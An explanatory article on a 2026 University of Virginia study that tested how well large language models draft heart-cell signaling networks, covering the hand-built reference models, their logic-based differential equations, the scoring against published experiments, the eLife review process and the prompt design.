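# The 2026 UVA Health study of large language models in biomedical research

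## What did the UVA researchers test, and why?

In 2026, biomedical engineers at the University of Virginia (UVA) tested whether large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence behind GPT, Gemini and Claude, can draft a working computer model of the signals inside a cell. In *Benchmarking biochemical networks generated by large language models*, Tewari, Dahl and colleagues gave each language model the parts lists of three heart-cell networks that scientists had assembled by hand, and asked which parts act on which. Depending on the network and the language model, the answers contained 24% to 65% of the known links. Simulations built from those answers matched only 6% to 33% of published experiments, while the hand-built networks match 77% to 95%.

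### From receptor to gene

Adrenaline acts on a heart-muscle cell from outside, by binding to a receptor, a protein that spans the cell's outer membrane. The receptor then changes shape on the inner side, which starts a series of reactions in the cell. Experimenters usually trigger these reactions with isoproterenol, a drug that stimulates the same receptors (β-adrenergic receptors). A diagram in *Initial Characterization of Stressed Transgenic Mice With Cardiomyocyte-Specific Overexpression of Protein Phosphatase 2C* shows the early steps. The stimulated receptor switches on a G protein on the inner face of the membrane, and the G protein switches on adenylyl cyclase, an enzyme that produces a small molecule called cyclic AMP (cAMP). cAMP activates protein kinase A, an enzyme that changes what other proteins do by attaching phosphate groups to them. Some of its targets are calcium channels,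 which then let more calcium into the cell, making the heart beat harder. For slower effects, an important target is CREB, a transcription factor, which is a protein that attaches to DNA and changes how often the cell reads particular genes.

In *Nuclear receptor subfamily 4 group A member 2 inhibits activation of ERK*, one hour of isoproterenol raised the messenger RNA of the gene NR4A2 88-fold in heart-muscle cells from adult rats. (Messenger RNA is the working copy a cell makes of a gene.) Four hours after treatment began, the level had dropped by 68%, and after a day it was nearly back to normal. Forskolin, a drug that raises cAMP without going through the receptor, had a similar effect, so the signal probably travels through cAMP.

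A cell runs many such relays at once, and they branch, merge and inhibit one another. Biologists draw them as a signaling network. Each node in the drawing is a gene, a protein, a small molecule such as cAMP, or an outcome for the whole cell, such as its size. Each arrow is a reaction, a term used more loosely here than in chemistry. It means only that one node stimulates or inhibits another, as in "cAMP stimulates protein kinase A." A perturbation is a change imposed on the cell, such as disabling a gene, blocking a receptor with a drug, or adding a dose of isoproterenol.

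### What a network model is for

The drawing alone is not enough to predict what a perturbation will do. Blocking one of two routes from a receptor to cell growth may achieve little, and blocking a node that feeds a dozen others may have unwanted effects. A computational network model attaches an equation to every node, so a computer can calculate how a change in one node spreads through the rest of the network.

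Tan, Buchholz and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive model identifies key network regulators of cardiomyocyte mechano-signaling*, used such a model to study valsartan/sacubitril, a combination drug for heart failure. In their simulations, the combination reduced stretch-induced growth in heart cells at lower concentrations than either component needed alone. They then simulated every pairing of the network's 94 nodes to find other drug targets that work better together. This came to more than 4,000 pairs, far more than a laboratory could practically test.

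*Mapping a genome-scale in vivo knockout screen to a mechanistic network model* (Watkins and Saucerman, 2026) describes a later use, which began with a public screen of 9,605 genes in mice. In that screen, 939 lines of mice with a disabled gene had abnormal hearts. The researchers were able to connect 37 genes to a model of heart-cell growth and simulated reducing each one. For five of the 37, the simulated effect agreed with the effect in the mice. When the researchers depleted three of those five (VAV2, RASA1 and LEPR) in rat heart cells, the cells grew less in response to a growth-promoting drug, as the simulations had predicted.

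Before researchers can model a network, they have to collect its links from published experiments. Tan and colleagues drew on 172 papers to build a network of 125 reactions, and set aside another 55 papers to test the finished model. *Context-independent essential regulatory interactions for apoptosis and hypertrophy in the cardiac signaling network* describes a different heart network, whose curators summarized 5,463 experimental results from 134 papers by hand to produce only 59 components. For each result, they recorded the cell type, any genetic manipulation, the input, the molecule measured, the direction and strength of the effect, and its timing. They kept the links that independent experiments had repeatedly confirmed. *Benchmarking of signaling networks generated by large language models* (Tewari, Dahl and Saucerman, 2025), the first version of the UVA study, calls this work a central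 hurdle because it takes a lot of time and experimental knowledge, and the published data are often incomplete.

A language model might shorten the work of assembling a network paper by paper. Its training text presumably includes much of the biology that a curator would read, so a scientist could ask it for a draft network instead. Tewari and colleagues saw reason for optimism in the high marks of general-purpose language models on the US Medical Licensing Examination and law exams, and in the success of other AI systems at predicting protein structures. Those results don't show that a language model can produce a network good enough to simulate. Answering an exam question usually takes a fact or two, whereas a simulated signal has to get through every reaction between the drug and the gene.

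As far as the UVA researchers knew, nobody had reported or benchmarked a predictive model of this kind. One peer reviewer of the paper by Tewari and colleagues objected that people in the field already recognize that general-purpose language models are not accurate enough for the task. That may be true, but people still need a figure to compare the next language model against. The researchers put their code and the language models' answers online so that others can make that comparison.

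### Three processes in the heart

The UVA researchers' three test cases all involved the heart. In each, they scored the language models' answers against a hand-built, experimentally tested reference network.

Hypertrophy is the enlargement of heart-muscle cells. Ryall's doctoral thesis, *Systems Analysis of the Cardiac Myocyte Hypertrophy Signaling Network*, which Saucerman supervised, lists exercise, pregnancy, heart attacks and high blood pressure among its causes, and says it raises the risk of heart failure and dangerous heart rhythms. Long-lasting stimulation of the β-adrenergic receptors also causes hypertrophy. *Downregulation of β-Adrenoceptors in Isoproterenol-Induced Cardiac Remodeling through HuR* explains that researchers use isoproterenol to produce an enlarged, scarred heart that they can study. The reference network for hypertrophy is the largest of the three. Khalilimeybodi,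 Paap and colleagues (2020), in *Context-specific network modeling identifies new crosstalk in β-adrenergic cardiac hypertrophy*, count 106 nodes and 191 reactions in it, with 17 receptors through which signals enter.

Fibroblast activation involves different cells, the fibroblasts, which maintain the fibrous material between the muscle cells and are quiet in a healthy adult heart. After injury, inflammation or mechanical stress, they can turn into myofibroblasts, which multiply faster and produce much more collagen. *Cardiac Fibrosis as a Dynamic Therapeutic Target* (2026) explains that this is hard to treat because the same activation contributes to both useful repair and harmful scarring, so a drug that suppresses all of it may do damage. The reference network for fibroblast activation has 91 nodes and 134 reactions.

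The remaining case is mechanosignaling, the response of heart-muscle cells to stretch. Tan and colleagues built its reference network. A heart under extra load grows, which helps at first. But as it enlarges, its altered shape puts more stress on the walls, the cells stretch further, and the growth continues even in patients whose drugs block the hormonal signals. Scientists understand the stretch-sensitive proteins at the start of this network less well than they understand hormone receptors, so this case is a harder test for any model that learns from the literature.

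All three reference networks came from Saucerman's laboratory. The reviewer who doubted the study's novelty also asked why the researchers had not used large public databases such as KEGG and Reactome. They replied that these databases are collections of reactions and pathways, not predictive models, and that experimenters have not validated them as such. This is a fair reason, since the second half of the test needs a model that can run, but it means the study graded the language models against one laboratory's reading of the literature.

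### Authors, versions and reviews

Jeffrey Saucerman led the study, and Jeevan Tewari and Benjamin Dahl contributed equally to it. B. Adam Bates and Jason Papin are the other authors. All five work in UVA's Department of Biomedical Engineering. Tewari, Dahl and Saucerman posted the first version on July 29, 2025, as a preprint, a paper made public before peer review. The journal *eLife* published the same text with reviews on January 22, 2026, a revision on July 13 and the final version of record on July 31. UVA Health, the university's health system, announced the results on September 16 in Barney (2026), *Test of Large Language Models Reveals Promise, Pitfalls for Biomedical Research*.

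The preprint tested GPT 4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7, which a reviewer described as "legacy models". For the revision, the researchers repeated the work with GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Pro-Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and the announcement reports these newer results. Because the reviewers wanted to see more than signaling, the researchers also added a test on the metabolism of a bacterium and changed "signaling networks" in the title to "biochemical networks".

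Under the model that eLife (2023) introduced, *eLife*'s editors decide which papers to send to reviewers, and the journal publishes all of those papers whatever the reviewers think. eLife's *What is a Reviewed Preprint?* explains that the reviews appear beside the paper, along with a short assessment and any reply from the authors. The authors then choose whether to revise and when to declare a version final. Publication in *eLife* is therefore less informative than publication in a traditional journal, and a reader has to look at the assessment.

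eLife rates papers on two fixed scales. In rising order, the significance of the findings can be "useful", "valuable", "important", "fundamental" or "landmark", and the strength of the evidence can be "inadequate", "incomplete", "solid", "convincing", "compelling" or "exceptional". In January, eLife rated *Benchmarking of signaling networks generated by large language models* "valuable" and "solid" but criticized its limited scope. In July, it raised both ratings one step, to "important" (implications beyond a single subfield) and "convincing" (appropriate, validated methods in line with the state of the art).

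These ratings are good but fairly common. In *The eLife Model*, an analysis of 2,051 articles, Adamson found that "important" and "convincing" are the most common ratings for final versions, at 49% and 41%. The rating for evidence rose between the first and final versions in 44% of articles, and the rating for significance rose in 20%. The meanings of the words are also not obvious. In *An empirical appraisal of eLife's assessment vocabulary*, Hardwicke, Schiavone and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people with graduate degrees to rate hypothetical studies described in these terms, and only 20% put the words for importance in the order that *eLife* intends.

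The higher marks for the revised version of *Benchmarking biochemical networks generated by large language models* came from the reviewing editor, Martin Graña of the Institut Pasteur de Montevideo. According to an editors' note, he assessed the revision without further input from the original reviewers and thought the researchers had done "an excellent job" of answering them. One of those reviewers had called the evaluation inadequate on four counts, including the small number of networks and the use of differential equations at all. These objections no longer appear in that reviewer's public review, only in the researchers' point-by-point reply. The other reviewer's public review still includes a complaint about outdated language models, although the revision had dealt with it. The "convincing" rating is therefore the editor's judgment of the revision and doesn't show that the harsher reviewer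 changed their mind.

The assessment also has the study slightly backwards. Its opening sentence presents the language models as a way to benchmark well-validated network models, but the study used the network models to test the language models.

The US National Institutes of Health and a pilot grant from the UVA Cancer Center paid for the work, and the researchers declared no competing interests.

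## How do the hand-built heart-cell models make predictions?

The researchers who built the reference networks used software to turn the networks' arrows into equations, then tested the equations against experiments they had not used to build the networks. Tewari and colleagues later ran the language models' answers through the same software and tested them against the same experiments.

### Where the arrows came from

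Ryall and colleagues published the hypertrophy network in 2012. It is based on the 14 best-established pathways of heart-cell growth, according to *Context-specific network modeling identifies new crosstalk in β-adrenergic cardiac hypertrophy* by Khalilimeybodi and colleagues. These pathways connect receptors to transcription factors, and then to genes and cell size.

Zeigler, Richardson and colleagues (2016) joined ten pathways into one network to model fibroblast activation in *A computational model of cardiac fibroblast signaling predicts context-dependent drivers of myofibroblast differentiation*. They drew the network from 177 papers, according to Saucerman's 2019 slides, *Systems pharmacology model to control cardiac fibrosis*. They required at least two citations for each reaction and preferred work on heart fibroblasts.

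To build the mechanosignaling network, Tan and colleagues first searched papers for proteins with some role in the heart's response to stretch. They then drew an arrow between two of these proteins if other papers confirmed that the two interact directly, even if those papers weren't about stretch. They counted a protein as a primary stretch sensor only if at least three studies showed either that pulling on it alone was enough to start a signal, or that adding it to an unresponsive cell made the cell respond. Five proteins met this standard. The network also includes four other proteins that respond to stretch by an unknown or disputed route.

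The 55 papers that Tan and colleagues set aside for testing were the ones in which someone had stretched rat heart-muscle cells in a dish. The percentages that Tewari and colleagues give for the three hand-built networks correspond to these counts:

| Reference network | Nodes | Reactions | Test experiments | Predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertrophy | 106 | 191 | 114 | 108 (94.74%) |
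| Fibroblast activation | 91 | 134 | 83 | 68 (81.93%) |
| Mechanosignaling | 94 | 125 | 172 | 133 (77.33%) |

The mechanosignaling figures contain a minor error. Tewari and colleagues list 171 experiments, but no whole number out of 171 gives 77.33%, while 133 out of 172 does. Tan and colleagues originally reported 134 out of 172.

### From an arrow to an equation

A traditional biochemical model of a pathway needs the concentration of each molecule and the speed of each reaction, but nobody has measured them for most of the arrows in these networks. A Boolean model avoids this problem by treating every node as either on or off, but it can't represent a weak signal or a partly effective drug.

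Kraeutler, Soltis and Saucerman developed a compromise called logic-based differential equations in *Modeling cardiac β-adrenergic signaling with normalized-Hill differential equations* (2010). All three reference networks use this method. Netflux, a free program from the same laboratory, writes the equations from a spreadsheet of nodes and reactions. *Logic-based modeling of biological networks with Netflux* (Clark, Chowkwale and colleagues, 2025) is a tutorial.

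Every node's activity is a fraction of its maximum, from 0 to 1. If a protein works only with a phosphate attached, its activity is the share of copies that carry the phosphate. A small molecule like cAMP has no inactive form, so its activity is its amount divided by the amount in a strongly stimulated cell.

The next step is to decide how strongly a node with activity *X* affects the node it points to. Kraeutler and colleagues use a Hill function, an S-shaped curve common in biochemistry:

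$$f(X)=\frac{B\,X^{n}}{K^{n}+X^{n}}$$

The exponent *n* (the Hill coefficient) sets how steep the curve is. A second number, the EC50, is the activity at which the sender has half its full effect. *B* and *K* are not free choices. They follow from three requirements: an inactive sender has no effect, so *f*(0) = 0; a sender at the EC50 has half its effect, so *f*(EC50) = 0.5; and a fully active sender has its full effect, so *f*(1) = 1. Solving for the constants gives

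$$B=\frac{EC_{50}^{\,n}-1}{2\,EC_{50}^{\,n}-1},\qquad K=(B-1)^{1/n}$$

This is what "normalized" refers to in the name. An ordinary Hill function approaches its maximum but never reaches it, so a signal can fade at every step of a long chain for purely mathematical reasons. Kraeutler and colleagues found that meeting only two of the three requirements, as earlier modelers had done, caused signals to shrink or grow along a pathway.

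If the sender inhibits its target, the effect is 1 − *f*(*X*), so an inactive inhibitor does not suppress the target and a fully active one shuts it off.

The target doesn't jump to its new activity at once. For a node *Y* with a single stimulating input *X*, the rate of change is

$$\frac{dY}{dt}=\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(W\,f(X)\,Y_{max}-Y\Big)$$

*W* is the weight, or strength, of the reaction, from 0 to 1. *Y*max is the highest activity the node can reach, and τ (tau) sets how slowly it responds. The first term in the brackets is the level the input pushes the node toward, and the second is the node's current level. When the two are equal, the node stops changing, a condition modelers call the steady state.

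Many nodes have several inputs, and the modeler chooses how they combine. With an AND rule, every input is necessary, and the program multiplies their effects: *f*(*X*₁) × *f*(*X*₂). With an OR rule, any one input is enough, and the formula is *f*(*X*₁) + *f*(*X*₂) − *f*(*X*₁)*f*(*X*₂). These match the probability formulas for "both" and "at least one" of two independent events.

In practice, modelers give almost every reaction and node the same default values: *W* = 1, EC50 = 0.5, *n* = 1.4, τ = 1, *Y*max = 1 and a starting activity of 0. With these values, *B* is about 2.565 and *K* about 1.377.

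### A three-node example

In an invented example, a network has a receptor, an enzyme and a gene. The receptor stimulates the enzyme, and both stimulate the gene. A constant dose of hormone holds the receptor at 0.7, and everything else has its default value.

The receptor's effect on the enzyme depends on 0.7 raised to the power 1.4, which is 0.607. The effect is then *f*(0.7) = 2.565 × 0.607 ÷ (1.565 + 0.607) = 0.717. The enzyme starts at 0, so it first rises at 0.717 per unit of time. The rise slows as the enzyme approaches its final level of 0.717, and after one time unit it has reached about 0.45.

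The receptor's effect on the gene is 0.717, and the same formula gives the enzyme's effect as *f*(0.717) = 0.734. If the gene needs both inputs (AND), it settles at 0.717 × 0.734 = 0.53. If either is enough (OR), it settles at 0.717 + 0.734 − 0.526 = 0.92.

Knocking out the enzyme in Netflux means setting its *Y*max to 0, which holds its activity at 0 whatever the receptor does. The gene's activity then falls to 0 under the AND rule, but only to 0.72 under the OR rule, because the gene still receives the receptor's signal.

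The size of the dose also matters. Suppose there is enough hormone to hold the receptor at 1:

| How the gene combines its inputs | Receptor at 0.7: normal, then knockout | Receptor at 1: normal, then knockout |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.53, then 0 | 1, then 0 |
| OR | 0.92, then 0.72 | 1, then 1 |

With the full dose and the OR rule, the knockout has no effect because the receptor alone drives the gene to its maximum. A model with too much input can therefore miss the effect of a drug even if every arrow in it is right. Tan and colleagues tried to avoid this by setting the stretch input to 0.7 and the other weights to 0.9. They chose these values to keep as many nodes as possible between 50% and 95% active.

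In the Netflux tutorial, Clark and colleagues build a network of five genes from the developing heart and knock out one of them, NKX2-5. In the laboratory experiment they use for comparison, two other genes, TBX1 and PITX2, were less active when there was less NKX2-5. In the simulation, those two genes still rise, but later than usual, because each has another input that can activate it. Clark and colleagues interpret the delay as a reduction and count it as agreement with the experiment. That interpretation is generous, because a delay alone would count as "no change" if only final activity levels were compared.

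### How an experiment gets a score

The reference networks are tested against published experiments in which researchers did something to heart cells and measured whether something else, such as a gene's activity, rose, fell or stayed the same. For example, isoproterenol raises the activity of ANP, a hormone gene that stressed heart cells switch on, and lowers the activity of SERCA, which encodes a calcium pump. The hand-built hypertrophy model predicts both changes correctly.

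To score the model on such a result, the modeler runs it without the perturbation until it settles, which gives the baseline. Then the modeler adds the perturbation, lets the model settle again and compares the measured node with its baseline. If the node has risen or fallen by more than a chosen threshold, the prediction is "increase" or "decrease". Otherwise, it is "no change". Validation accuracy is the share of experiments for which the prediction matches the label from the published experiment.

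The baseline depends on the experiment. To test the effect of stretch, Tan and colleagues compared stretched cells with unstretched ones. To test a drug that blocks a node during stretch, they compared stretched cells given the drug with cells that were only stretched.

This scoring ignores the size of a change, so the 88-fold rise in NR4A2 after isoproterenol would get the same label as a 10% rise. That seems fair for equations with default parameters, which shouldn't be expected to predict amounts. But it makes a high score weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model can get every direction right and still be useless for choosing a dose.

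The experimental labels also contain errors. Khalilimeybodi and colleagues recorded an increase or decrease only where the original paper had found a statistically significant difference. A small experiment can easily miss a real effect, which they would then have labeled "no change".

The threshold for counting a change can noticeably affect a model's measured accuracy. Tan and colleagues used 5%, which they called stricter than the tests of the earlier hypertrophy and fibroblast networks. Of the mechanosignaling model's 38 wrong predictions, 18 were changes in the right direction that were too small to count. A lower threshold that counted all 18 would have raised accuracy from 78% to 88%, as long as it didn't make any correct "no change" predictions wrong. The three hand-built networks' percentages are therefore not quite comparable, and the mechanosignaling network is probably less far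 behind the other two than it looks.

Tan and colleagues describe the 5% threshold as a relative change in one place and an absolute change in another, so it is unclear which applies. A node that falls from 0.20 to 0.18 has a relative change of 10% but an absolute change of only 0.02, which makes it a "decrease" by the first definition and "no change" by the second.

Khalilimeybodi and colleagues used a threshold of 1% when they retested the hypertrophy network. They explain that the model responds too weakly to perturbations, partly because of AND rules with many inputs. In the example above, an input at 0.7 has an effect of 0.717, and multiplying four such effects gives only 0.26. To correct for this, they rewrote the AND formula so that four effects of 0.717 give 0.717.

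Tewari and colleagues don't state which threshold they applied to the signaling networks, or whether it was the same for all three. More seriously, they don't report how many of the test experiments have "no change" as the right answer. A network missing so many arrows that no signal reaches the measured node would predict "no change" every time, so its score would be the share of "no change" experiments in the test. That score would be 23% if 40 of the 172 mechanosignaling experiments had that answer, and 3% if five did. Without the count, a reader can't tell how much of a low score comes from real predictions.

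Clark and colleagues write that validation experiments typically involve increases or decreases, so "no change" is probably the right answer for only a minority of them. Tan and colleagues mention seven cases in which their model predicted that blocking a node would have an effect and experimenters saw none, so the mechanosignaling test probably contains at least a few "no change" results.

### Easy and hard predictions

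Tan and colleagues' model correctly predicted the results of all 52 experiments in which researchers stretched the cells without blocking a node, but only 82 of the 120 (68%) in which they did both.

The 68% is a better guide to how well the model works than the perfect score. The researchers included a protein in the network only if it was known to respond to stretch or was needed to connect others that do, so the model is likely to predict that stretch affects its nodes, whatever the exact route of the signal. Predicting what happens when a drug blocks a node partway along that route requires the right routes and the right AND and OR rules.

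The 94.74% figure for the hypertrophy network needs more caution. Khalilimeybodi and colleagues point out that the original tests only covered adding a hormone or other outside signal, and none involved blocking a node inside the cell. They collected a larger set of 450 results, including many with inhibitors, and ran the network again with its original default parameters. Its predictions were right more than 80% of the time for the kinds of experiment in the original tests, about 60% of the time when cells were made to produce extra copies of a node, and 24% of the time when a node was blocked. Random guesses among the three labels would be right about 33% of the time.

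Khalilimeybodi and colleagues suggest that the model's wrong predictions came from equal weights on all reactions, wrong AND and OR rules, and missing arrows. The model did especially badly on the calcium-dependent enzymes CaMKII and calcineurin, correctly predicting only two of the 13 results involving them in the isoproterenol tests. The researchers then used a computer to try every possible new arrow, and the results favored links from these two enzymes to the start of a growth pathway. Experiments with inhibitors in rat heart cells supported the new links.

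A network that fails a test badly can still lead researchers to something new. But 94.74% is not the accuracy to expect when the hypertrophy model predicts the effect of a new drug that blocks a node.

### Are there too many parameters?

The reviewer who had doubted the novelty of the study by Tewari and colleagues also thought that simulating the networks was pointless. The reviewer wrote that equations for such complex systems are "meaningless" because they contain so many parameters and the results can change drastically with the parameters' values. The reviewer also quoted an old joke, credited in the review to Richard Feynman, that four parameters are enough to fit an elephant and a fifth will make its trunk wiggle.

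The researchers replied that the joke was John von Neumann's, as Enrico Fermi had recalled it, and that it had little to do with their work because they were not fitting equations to data. They had validated the hand-built models on experiments that were not used to build them. They also listed Nobel Prizes for work with differential equations, on subjects ranging from nerve impulses to the atmosphere. Those prizes show that differential equations are a respected method, but they don't help determine whether these three models have good parameters.

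The researchers are mostly right about fitting. The hypertrophy network has 191 reactions and 106 nodes, each with three parameters, for a total of 891. Nobody adjusted these one by one to fit the 114 experiments, though there would be more than enough of them to do so. Ryall and colleagues used the default values from Kraeutler and colleagues' model, and Tan and colleagues chose values that kept the nodes in a useful range, without reference to the test results.

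A later fibroblast model is closer to what the reviewer had in mind. In *Fibroblast mechanotransduction network predicts targets for mechano-adaptive infarct therapies*, Rogers and Richardson tried a range of values for the EC50 and *n* to find those that gave the highest accuracy on the validation experiments. Even so, 174 reactions share these two values, which leaves little room for overfitting.

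The AND and OR rules give a modeler more freedom than the default numbers do. When Tan and colleagues replaced every AND in the mechanosignaling network with an OR, accuracy fell from 78% to 51%, and lowering the weights to compensate never brought it above 70%. They based most of the rules on known biochemistry but inferred some by comparing published experiments. This was fair because the test papers were separate. But the rules are still judgments that greatly affect the score, so it isn't quite accurate to say that "nothing was fitted".

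The reviewer's other point, that results depend on parameter values nobody knows, is harder to dismiss. Tan and colleagues tested this by drawing 100 random sets of values for each kind of parameter. Accuracy stayed above 70% when they varied *Y*max by up to 20% and the others by up to 30%. This is somewhat reassuring, but the true strengths of two reactions in a cell could easily differ by much more than 30%.

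In a more demanding test in 2010, Kraeutler and colleagues compared a 25-node model of the β-adrenergic pathway, built using only default values, with a detailed biochemical model of the same pathway that had 88 parameters. In both models, they changed one node at a time and recorded the effect on every other node. The sizes of the effects in the two models had a correlation of 0.75. The models agreed on whether an effect was positive, negative or absent in 457 of 484 cases (94%), and gave opposite directions in only three. Crude parameters can therefore predict the direction of an effect nearly as well as carefully chosen ones. However, the pathway was small and well understood, and the detailed model came from the same laboratory.

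The retest of the hypertrophy network is better evidence for the reviewer's point. Khalilimeybodi and colleagues adjusted just four default values, each shared across the network, to fit their new data. Accuracy on the inhibitor experiments rose from 24% to 63%, though the 63% measures fit rather than prediction because it comes from the same data they used for the adjustment. Parameters clearly matter for the kind of prediction that would be most useful in drug research.

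Still, "meaningless" is too strong a word for the model's results. A model with arbitrary results would not get 82 of 120 inhibitor experiments right, and its predictions would not hold up in new experiments. The three genes that Watkins and Saucerman tested in rat cells behaved as predicted, though they were favorable candidates because the model's predictions for them already matched the mouse results.

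Some of the gap between the language models' networks and the hand-built ones in the UVA study could come from the parameter values. Tewari and colleagues simulated the language models' versions with each reference network's original values. This keeps the comparison simple, but Tan and colleagues had chosen their values to suit their own network. With a different set of arrows, the same values might leave many nodes too weak to pass the threshold, or so close to their maximum that blocking an input has no effect. Tewari and colleagues did not report trying other values for the language models' networks.

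### Three networks from one laboratory

Saucerman developed the fibroblast network, one of the three reference networks, with Zeigler, Richardson and Holmes. He worked on mechanosignaling with researchers at the University of California San Diego, and also helped create the equations and Netflux.

Because the three networks share an origin, they use the same kind of equations and nearly the same defaults. If a language model does better on one network than on another in a benchmark, the software is unlikely to be the reason.

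The disadvantage is that people who work together tend to make similar choices, and many choices in a network diagram have no single right answer. In the β-adrenergic pathway, a biologist can correctly draw an arrow from the receptor straight to cAMP or insert the G protein and adenylyl cyclase between them. A language model that gives the short version when the reference has the long one loses credit for all three arrows, and its own arrow counts as an error. If the three networks came from unrelated laboratories, these habits would partly cancel out.

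The builders also selected the test papers and classified the findings as "increase", "decrease" or "no change", so the high scores of the hand-built networks depend on their judgment in both building and testing. There is no sign that they abused it. Khalilimeybodi and colleagues, who worked in the same laboratory, published the unflattering 24% result. The method has also worked for researchers other than Saucerman. Clark and colleagues cite an artery-wall model by Irons and Humphrey among those with validation accuracies above 70%.

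## How did the researchers get a network out of a language model?

For the published version, Tewari and colleagues questioned GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Pro-Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 about each reference network, 20 nodes at a time. They wrote a program that sent the prompts through each company's application programming interface (API), which lets software use a language model directly. Using an API instead of a chat window lets researchers fix the settings, repeat the same prompts exactly and avoid extra chat features such as memory of earlier conversations.

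### The prompts

The first message contains the list of nodes, under the words "List of genes and other signaling nodes:". Many entries are gene symbols, the short official names of genes. ADRB2, for example, is the gene for one of the receptors that isoproterenol stimulates. The researchers took the symbols from the reference network's annotations, so every gene on the list belongs to that network.

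In the next message, the researchers ask for "direct interactions" that are "supported by available literature" between the first 20 entries and other nodes on the list. They want "more than 0 but fewer than" a set maximum. For each interaction, the language model has to give the node that acts, the node it acts on, and whether the first stimulates or inhibits the second.

The program then sends a message that begins "That looks great!" and requests the same for the next 20 nodes. It repeats this message until the list runs out. If the list has one entry per node, the hypertrophy network takes six rounds and the other two take five each.

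The compliment is automatic, so it follows bad answers as well as good ones. Because a language model's output depends on everything earlier in the conversation, praising a poor first batch could encourage more poor answers. Tewari and colleagues don't report testing this.

The prompt also leaves out some context that a human expert would want. The researchers filled its slot for the type of network with "cardiac hypertrophy", "fibroblast" or "mechanosignaling". Only the first mentions the heart. Fibroblasts exist all over the body, and many kinds of cell respond to stretch, but the reference networks describe heart cells. Some gene names on the lists may have been clues to this. The researchers attribute some of the missing reactions to biology specific to one cell type, but for two of the three networks they never named the cell type in full.

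The word "direct" could also be a problem, because a language model that followed the instruction strictly would leave out some arrows that the reference network contains. The word makes sense for two proteins that touch, but the lists also include outcomes such as cell size, which no protein acts on directly in that sense.

The researchers set the maximum at the largest number of connections in the reference network, presumably that of its best-connected node. The wording doesn't make clear whether this limit applies to each node or to the whole batch of 20, but a per-node limit fits the answers better. The answers contained a few hundred reactions per network. For six batches to produce that many, a batch-wide limit would have to be well above 30, which would be a lot of links for one node.

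The lower limit of one link per node probably matters more, because a language model that can't identify a link for a node must either guess or break the rule. The rule also provides the information that every gene belongs in the network, which a researcher starting with a new list of genes wouldn't have.

Tewari and colleagues write that they "optimized" the prompt, but they don't describe the other wordings they tried or how they chose among them. If they picked the one that scored best against the reference networks, the published scores would be slightly inflated. If they only checked that the answers came back in a usable form, a better prompt might raise the scores.

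### Ten answers to the same prompts

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score *z* for every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of choosing token *i*, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the next word has a 70% chance of being "stimulation" and a 30% chance of being "inhibition". At 0.5, the chances would be 84% and 16%, and close to 0, the software would choose "stimulation" almost every time.

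Tewari and colleagues set the temperature to 1.0, so the same prompts can produce a different network on each run. They therefore ran each of the nine pairs of language model and reference network ten times, which gave 90 networks. If the batches were as described above, these networks came from about 480 separate replies.

The replicates show how much the answers vary by chance. The researchers also used them as a rough measure of confidence. A reaction that appears in nine runs out of ten gets a confidence of 0.9. In their reply to the reviewers, Tewari and colleagues caution that this measure is highly sensitive to temperature. In the example above, "stimulation" would appear in about seven runs out of ten at one temperature and in eight or nine at the other, although the model's underlying scores are the same.

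Ten runs of the same prompts can't show how much the result depends on the prompts. If the word "direct" discourages a certain kind of arrow, it will do so in all ten runs. Trying a few rewordings, with fewer runs of each, would have been more informative, since the main uncertainty is whether another scientist who worded the prompts differently would get a similar network.

The researchers limited the output to 10,000 tokens. A reaction in their format takes perhaps 30 tokens, so the limit leaves room for more than 300 reactions, which is plenty for a batch of 20 nodes. But Tewari and colleagues describe the language models as "reasoning models", which work through a problem in text before answering, and APIs commonly count that text toward the limit. The researchers don't state how much reasoning they allowed or whether any reply reached the limit.

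### From an answer to a simulation

One of the answers quoted in the 2025 version of the study is "ADRB2 stimulates RAC1". RAC1 is a protein that works as a switch in several signaling pathways. In the 2026 version, the same answer would arrive in JSON, a standard text format for data:

```
{"source_node": "ADRB2", "target_node": "RAC1", "action": "stimulation"}
```

Tewari and colleagues specified the three labels. They used the APIs' structured output feature, which makes the reply follow a given form, so their program did not have to interpret sentences.

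Tewari and colleagues then compare the reaction with the reference network. If the reference also has an arrow from this receptor to RAC1, the reaction adds to the language model's recall. Otherwise, it counts as a false positive. They apply this label only tentatively, because a reaction missing from the reference may still be real.

The program then converts the list of reactions into Netflux format, where the example becomes `ADRB2 => RAC1`. An inhibiting reaction has an exclamation mark before the sender. Netflux builds the model as it does for the reference network, with the same parameter values.

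Each answer from the language model names one sender and one target, so it can't express an AND rule, in which a gene needs two nodes to stimulate it together. For their main simulations, Tewari and colleagues got around this by using pruned networks, which keep only the reactions that also appear in the reference network and follow its AND rules. The pruned networks are therefore partly the work of the human curators, who chose the nodes, logic and parameters and determined which of the language model's reactions stayed in. The researchers also simulated the full networks.

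### What the list of genes gives away

The hypertrophy network has 106 nodes, so there are 106 × 106 = 11,236 possible arrows, counting both directions and arrows from a node to itself. The reference contains 191 of them, or 1.7%. Finding those is still hard, but the list of nodes narrows the search considerably, because the roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes would allow some 400 million possible arrows.

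The peer reviewer who called the simulations meaningless also objected that researchers usually don't know in advance which genes matter. The reviewer suggested a more realistic test, in which the list would mix genes from the reference network with genes that aren't in it. A good language model should leave the extra genes out.

Tewari and colleagues agreed that this would be interesting, but replied that there is no "ground truth" of absent genes to score against, because biological networks are always incompletely known. A gene missing from the hypertrophy network may be irrelevant to heart growth, or it may belong in the network but nobody has connected it yet.

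The reply is right about borderline genes, but the researchers accept the same uncertainty about arrows. To calculate precision, they treat the 11,045 arrows missing from the hypertrophy reference as negatives, and warn that some could be real. They could have done the same for genes. They could also have chosen extra genes that are very unlikely to matter, such as the gene for rhodopsin, the light-sensitive protein of the retina. Few biologists would dispute that a language model was wrong if it connected rhodopsin to heart-cell growth. The prompt would also have to change, because it currently requires at least one link for every entry.

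In the 2025 version, Tewari and colleagues suggested that future studies could take their gene lists from proteomics or transcriptomics, methods that measure which proteins or RNA molecules a cell contains. Those lists often have thousands of entries, most unrelated to the process a researcher is studying. Choosing the relevant ones would be a large part of the work, and this study does not show how well a language model would do it.

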